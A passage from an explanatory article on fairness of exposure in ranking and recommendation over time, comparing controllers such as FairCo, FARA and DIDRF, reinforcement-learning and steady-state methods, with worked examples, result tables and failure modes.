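| 3 | 0.016 | A1 A2 B1 A3 B2 B3 | 0.687, 0.414 | 0.480 | 0.160 |

In the second round, the boost raises B1's score from 0.770 to 0.808, above all three men. Group B recovers more than half of its shortfall, so its boost shrinks and two men return to the top in the third round. The shortfall then grows again, and the fourth ranking puts two women first. The total shortfall keeps rising and falling within limits, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

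The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the controller reacts. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value that worked well throughout the experiments by Morik and colleagues, the first three lists here would all be sorted by score. A larger value corrects faster but can make the rankings swing back and forth.

Morik and colleagues prove that the average disparity shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of rankings, however unfair the past was. For two groups, starting from time $\tau_0$, their bound is

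$$|D_\tau| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\max\!\left(\tau_0\,|D_{\tau_0}|,\; \frac{1}{\lambda} + \Delta\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest disparity that a single ranking can add. The term $1/\lambda$ appears because relevance scores lie between 0 and 1. Once the shortfall exceeds $1/\lambda$, the boost exceeds 1 and the whole lagging group moves to the top. In the example, the bound is about 10.4 divided by the number of rounds, far above the disparities in the table.

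The proof assumes that the relevance estimates have settled and that a group ranked on top always gets at least as much exposure per unit of relevance as the group below it. The second assumption fails when the groups' average scores are 0.81 and 0.02, as in the earlier example, because the lower-scoring group gets more than its share of exposure even in last place. The controller would then keep increasing a boost that can't change anything.

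In the news simulation described earlier, correcting the clicks left most of the unfairness. Adding FairCo reduced it substantially with a small loss of ranking quality, and this result held for groups of very different sizes. A linear program that solved for the best ranking at each step did no better and took much more computation. FairCo also worked with personalized lists of 100 films, although that test used simulated clicks and a model to fill in missing ratings.

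### Targets with a deadline

FairCo pursues its target indefinitely. A platform may prefer a specific goal, such as giving local artists half of all exposure next month. Brantley and colleagues treat such a goal as a total that the rankings should reach by a deadline. If $s_T$ is the exposure delivered by the deadline, $\theta$ is the target and $\phi$ is the penalty for each missing unit, the platform maximizes

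$$\text{total usefulness to users} \;-\; \phi\,\max(0,\ \theta - s_T).$$

The penalty limits how much relevance the platform will sacrifice, and exceeding the target costs nothing in itself.

They compare three controllers, each with a different way of determining whether the platform is behind its target. Suppose the target for local artists is 700 units of exposure in a week. After two days, an even schedule would have delivered 200, but the artists have received only 150. The myopic controller applies the full penalty for the missing 50 units, as if the deadline were today. The stationary controller adds a boost that grows with the shortfall, up to a maximum of $\phi$. When exposure and usefulness have the same position weights, this is a proportional controller like FairCo. The predictive controller forecasts exposure for the remaining days. If local artists are popular at weekends and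 would get another 560 units without help, it adds no boost.

Brantley and colleagues tested the controllers on KuaiRec, the short-video dataset, and on television viewing records. With a high penalty, all three came close to their targets, but the myopic controller reduced usefulness much more than the other two. Those two did about equally well on KuaiRec, which has no time pattern to exploit. The predictive controller did best on the television data, where the goal was to double the exposure of a late-night channel. An even schedule would also promote such a channel in the daytime, when few people want it.

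For platforms with several aims, *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) presents a more general method. It adjusts each item's score according to how much a chosen objective would improve if the item got more exposure. One objective is to show each job ad evenly to different groups of users, which resembles the housing requirement. The method converges to the best compromise at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of requests, so a hundred times as many requests reduce the error bound tenfold. It assumes that the mix of users stays the same and that the platform already knows what each item is worth to each user.

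### Planning several lists together

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *FARA* that correcting one list at a time sacrifices more relevance than necessary. In their example, item A is the most relevant and item C the least, but C has had too little exposure. A greedy method puts C first in the next list. FARA might instead keep A first and put C second in several lists.

Suppose items A, B and C have relevances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Putting C first once gives it 0.50 more exposure than the original order and lowers users' expected utility by 0.26. Putting it second four times gives it 0.52 more exposure and lowers utility by only 0.16, because only B loses exposure, whereas putting C first also takes exposure from A. If fairness requires A to lose exposure, spreading the correction over more lists won't reduce the total loss in utility, because users' total utility depends only on how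 much exposure each item gets overall, as long as the utility measure covers the whole list.

FARA therefore chooses each item's total exposure first. For a search the platform expects to receive many times, a quadratic program finds how much extra exposure each item should get to make the totals as fair as possible. The plan must preserve at least a set fraction of the best possible relevance for users, and it can't give an item more exposure than it would get by being ranked first every time. A second step builds ranked lists that deliver the planned exposure.

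A plan may be less useful if the value of exposure changes while the plan is in effect. Li and colleagues compared FARA and FairCo with their own method, DIDRF, which gives an item more priority when its income is behind and exposure is currently valuable to it. They used a standard set of search results and based the patterns of income over time on real advertising records. The table shows each method at its fairest setting.

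| Method | Unfairness, constant income per view | Unfairness, changing income per view | Ranking quality kept (constant, changing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairCo | 12.22 | 2.22 | 83%, 86% |
| FARA | 11.97 | 2.57 | 85%, 87% |
| DIDRF | 11.55 | 1.21 | 86%, 88% |

The two unfairness columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. With constant income, the three methods' unfairness scores are within 6 percent of one another. With changing income, FairCo's unfairness is 83 percent higher than DIDRF's, and FARA's is more than twice DIDRF's. All three methods had access to exact income data, so the test doesn't show how unequal incomes become when a platform considers only exposure. The researchers also assigned income patterns to documents arbitrarily, which removes any link between a document's characteristics and its income.

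### Meeting a target is not the same as closing a gap

These methods can all deliver a chosen amount of exposure or income over time, but none of them models how the target changes later relevance. In the notation of the general test, they control the running total of exposure $e_t$ and leave out the update $f$.

Suppose two groups have average relevances of 0.50 and 0.40, and each unit of exposure raises a group's relevance by 0.02 because its members gain experience. If their average exposures always add up to 1 and stay proportional to relevance, the groups reach 0.72 and 0.58 after 20 rounds. The gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.14, although FairCo's measure of unfairness is zero throughout. Under exposure parity, they would reach 0.70 and 0.60, and the gap would stay at 0.10.

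Brantley and colleagues leave this problem to whoever sets the target. They argue that it is easier to learn how small suppliers' share of exposure affects the number of suppliers than to trace the effects of millions of rankings. This division of work seems sensible. A controller can meet the current exposure target every day while the platform watches an outcome, such as income or retention, and revises the target every few months. But someone has to revise the target, and a platform that only checks whether the controller met it won't learn when it needs to change.

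### Learning a policy that anticipates change

Reinforcement learning is meant to account for later effects automatically. An algorithm tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this approach in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*. The state is a user's recent history, the action is a list of items, and the reward is the number of items the user responds to. To limit unfairness, they cap the share of recommendations that go to popular items, defined as the 20 percent with the most impressions.

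Items can move between the popular and unpopular groups as their impressions change. If the groups were fixed, an unpopular item that attracted many clicks would keep filling the places reserved for unpopular items even after it became popular, and the rest of its group would stay hidden.

The next table shows results for lists of 20 films, using MovieLens data. Accuracy is a standard measure of ranking quality, in percent. The re-ranking method applies Singh and Joachims's linear program to the ordinary recommender's lists.

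| Method | Limit on popular items | Accuracy, 100,000 ratings | Popular share, 100,000 ratings | Accuracy, 1 million ratings | Popular share, 1 million ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | None | 5.7 | 99.9% | 4.6 | 99.8% |
| Re-ranking | Exposure rule | 4.4 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 98.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 9.3 | 85.9% | 6.4 | 91.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 7.1 | 65.5% | 5.1 | 71.4% |
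| Reinforcement learning | 40% | 2.9 | 36.9% | 3.5 | 61.4% |

The third row's limit of 100 percent restricts nothing, so its high accuracy comes from a better learner and is little evidence about fairness. Compared with that row, the 80 percent limit lowers accuracy by 20 to 24 percent, and the 40 percent limit lowers it by 45 to 69 percent. On the larger dataset, the strictest version also exceeded its limit by a wide margin.

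In a test of 400 successive recommendations, Ge and colleagues found that their method kept exposure more equal than re-ranking did, although exposure fluctuated more. The re-ranking method updated its popularity groups only after every 100 recommendations, while their method adapted continuously. Some of the advantage may therefore come from more frequent updates, which a simple controller could also make. Their method's state also describes only users, so the method can't predict that a creator will improve or leave.

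According to De Pasquale and colleagues, reinforcement learning for recommendation is still largely experimental and not widely used in production. Optimizing for the long run is possible at scale, at least for user satisfaction. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) deployed and tested a system on YouTube that uses predictions of short-term behavior to choose lists for long-term satisfaction. Fairness to providers was not its stated objective. *Consequential Ranking Algorithms and Long-term Welfare* (2019) presents a method that balances closeness to today's most useful ranking against later welfare, but evaluates it only on observational data.

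### Choosing the steady state first

Rateike and colleagues start from the result they want and use the convergence theorem described under the general test to find a policy that leads there. Let $\mu_s$ be the steady distribution of scores in group $s$, and let $P_s^\pi$ contain the chances of moving from one score to another under policy $\pi$. The method searches for a policy with the highest long-run profit, or another objective, subject to

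$$\mu_s = \mu_s P_s^{\pi} \ \text{ for each group}, \qquad \text{unfairness}(\mu, \pi) \le \epsilon .$$

As an example of this search, suppose people have either a high or a low score, and a high scorer drops to a low score with probability 0.2 each round. In group A, a low scorer becomes a high scorer with probability 0.4 if selected for a job and 0.1 otherwise. In group B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. If employers select 20 percent of low scorers in both groups, a low scorer's chance of moving up is 0.16 in group A and 0.10 in group B. The share of high scorers settles where equal numbers move up and down, at 0.16/0.36 = 44 percent in group A and 0.10/0.30 = 33 percent in group B. To raise group B's share to 44 percent, employers would have to select 44 percent of its low scorers.

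Under the new policy, the difference shrinks by 36 percent per round and takes six rounds to fall below one percentage point. A one-time training program would remove the wait by bringing group B to 44 percent immediately, and the new policy would then keep the groups equal. Without the new policy, the gain from training would fade. Rateike and colleagues draw the same distinction for subsidies, which can make the transition fairer without changing where the system settles.

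The method requires records that follow people over time, including how their scores changed after selection and after rejection. The records can come from another institution if scores change in the same way there. To test how much data the method needs, the researchers simulated repeated decisions using criminal-record data from the United States. They allowed the approval rates of people who would succeed to differ by up to 0.01 between groups.

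| Source of information about how scores change | Profit at the steady state | Unfairness at the steady state | Total unfairness over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge | 0.0489 | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| Past records only | 0.0486 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Learning from scratch during use | 0.0425 | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| Past records, then updates over ten steps | 0.0486 | 0.010 | 5.1 |

Training the model only on past records produced almost the full profit but seven times the permitted unfairness, so good financial results don't show that the model is accurate enough. Updating the model during use nearly solved this problem. For reoffending, however, ten updates could take 20 years, because datasets typically follow people for two years. The simulation also relied on an assumption about how scores change.

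If the search finds no solution, then under the same assumptions no policy can hold the system in the chosen state, so the platform has to change the target or something outside the ranking.

### How these methods fail

Methods that choose a steady state depend most on the accuracy of their model. In the example above, if high scorers in group B dropped back with probability 0.25 instead of 0.20, the group would settle at 39 percent instead of 44. A proportional controller doesn't need such a model, but it keeps correcting the quantity it measures even if that quantity is a poor target. Reinforcement learning carries the further risk that a system rewarded for future clicks will learn to change users' interests. Brantley and colleagues list manipulation of users among their reasons for preferring explicit targets.

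**Missing group data.** When a platform has to guess people's groups, a controller can close the measured gap in exposure and leave much of the real one. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, have average exposures of 1.2 and 0.8, and the platform guesses each person's group correctly 80 percent of the time. It then measures a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.40. If it closes that gap by adding 0.12 to everyone labeled B and subtracting 0.12 from everyone labeled A, the real averages become 1.13 and 0.87, so about 64 percent of the original gap remains even though the measured gap is zero.

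**Delayed feedback.** Exposure data arrive quickly, but data on orders or hires can take weeks. If a seller is 300 orders short and a boost brings 20 extra orders a day, the shortfall disappears after 15 days. If the platform learns about orders 30 days late, it may keep the full boost for 30 days, and by then the seller is 300 orders ahead. A smaller boost reduces the overshoot but corrects the shortfall more slowly.

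**Short-run loss to users.** In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the fairest settings reduced ranking quality for users by between 12 and 17 percent. Users who leave because of this won't get any later benefit. The penalty $\phi$ and FARA's minimum relevance both limit this loss, so a platform should set them before the target.

Exposure parity can reward a group of providers for adding listings that nobody wants. If a group has three listings with an average exposure of 0.55 and adds three that nobody sees, its average falls to 0.275, and a controller would respond by boosting the whole group. FairCo avoids this if the new listings have no relevance, because the group's average relevance also halves. It doesn't stop a group from gaining by copying a good listing, which lowers average exposure but leaves average relevance unchanged. An income target has a different weakness, because a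 seller who converts fewer views into sales would get more views.

### Matching the rule to the feedback loop

The table gives a first rule to try for each kind of feedback. A platform with several feedback loops should start with the one that contributes most to the gap.

| What the platform finds | Long-run target | Rule to try first | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups gain equally from exposure, and early advantages fade | Exposure | A one-shot rule, such as exposure parity | Whether the gap in outcomes keeps shrinking |
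| The system learns scores from clicks on its own lists | Exposure in proportion to relevance | Corrected clicks and exploration, followed by a controller such as FairCo | Estimates for rarely shown items |
| Exposure is worth more at certain times or places | Income | Rotation of the best slots, or an income controller if the data are reliable | Income per view in each group |
| A first job builds a record that later employers use | Qualifications | Reserved places at the point of entry | Success of the last people selected |
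| Selection harms people who fail | Qualifications | Training or better terms before any increase in selection | Change in scores after failure |
| Recommendations create links | Network size | A share of recommendations based on acceptance rates and viewers' activity, or the state-dependent link rule | Homophily, and which group makes links as viewers |
| Providers leave if their audience is too small | Retention of providers | Relevance-scaled exposure floors | Everyone present at the start, including those who left |
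| Users leave because the system serves their group badly | Retention of users | Equal service or error rates | Departures and newcomers in each group |
| Employers or buyers discriminate among people they have seen | Hires or income | A remedy outside the ranking | Choices among equally qualified people |

A one-shot rule is good enough if the gap closes fast enough to help the people now affected. In the general test, when both groups convert exposure equally well, the gap after each round is $r + ke$ times the previous one. With monthly rounds and a multiplier of 0.90, the gap halves in about seven months, so a platform can keep its simple rule and check the gap occasionally. With a multiplier of 0.99, halving takes nearly six years, longer than many sellers or job seekers will stay. A platform in that position should give the disadvantaged group more than parity for a while, or weaken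 whatever makes early advantages last.

Adjusting the ranking is the wrong remedy if more exposure mostly leads to more rejections. If employers hire members of group B half as often as equally qualified members of group A, group B needs twice as much exposure for equal hiring. In a list of six with three from each group, group B can get at most 1.8 times as much. Even where the ranking can provide enough exposure, members of group B would need twice as many applications per job. Hiding names in the first round or acting against employers who discriminate would address the discrimination more directly.

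A platform can also help people improve after a rejection. In a loan simulation, Rateike and colleagues kept the lending policy fixed and assumed that rejected applicants received effective advice on how to qualify. The share of likely repayers who got loans rose from about 81 to 94 percent.
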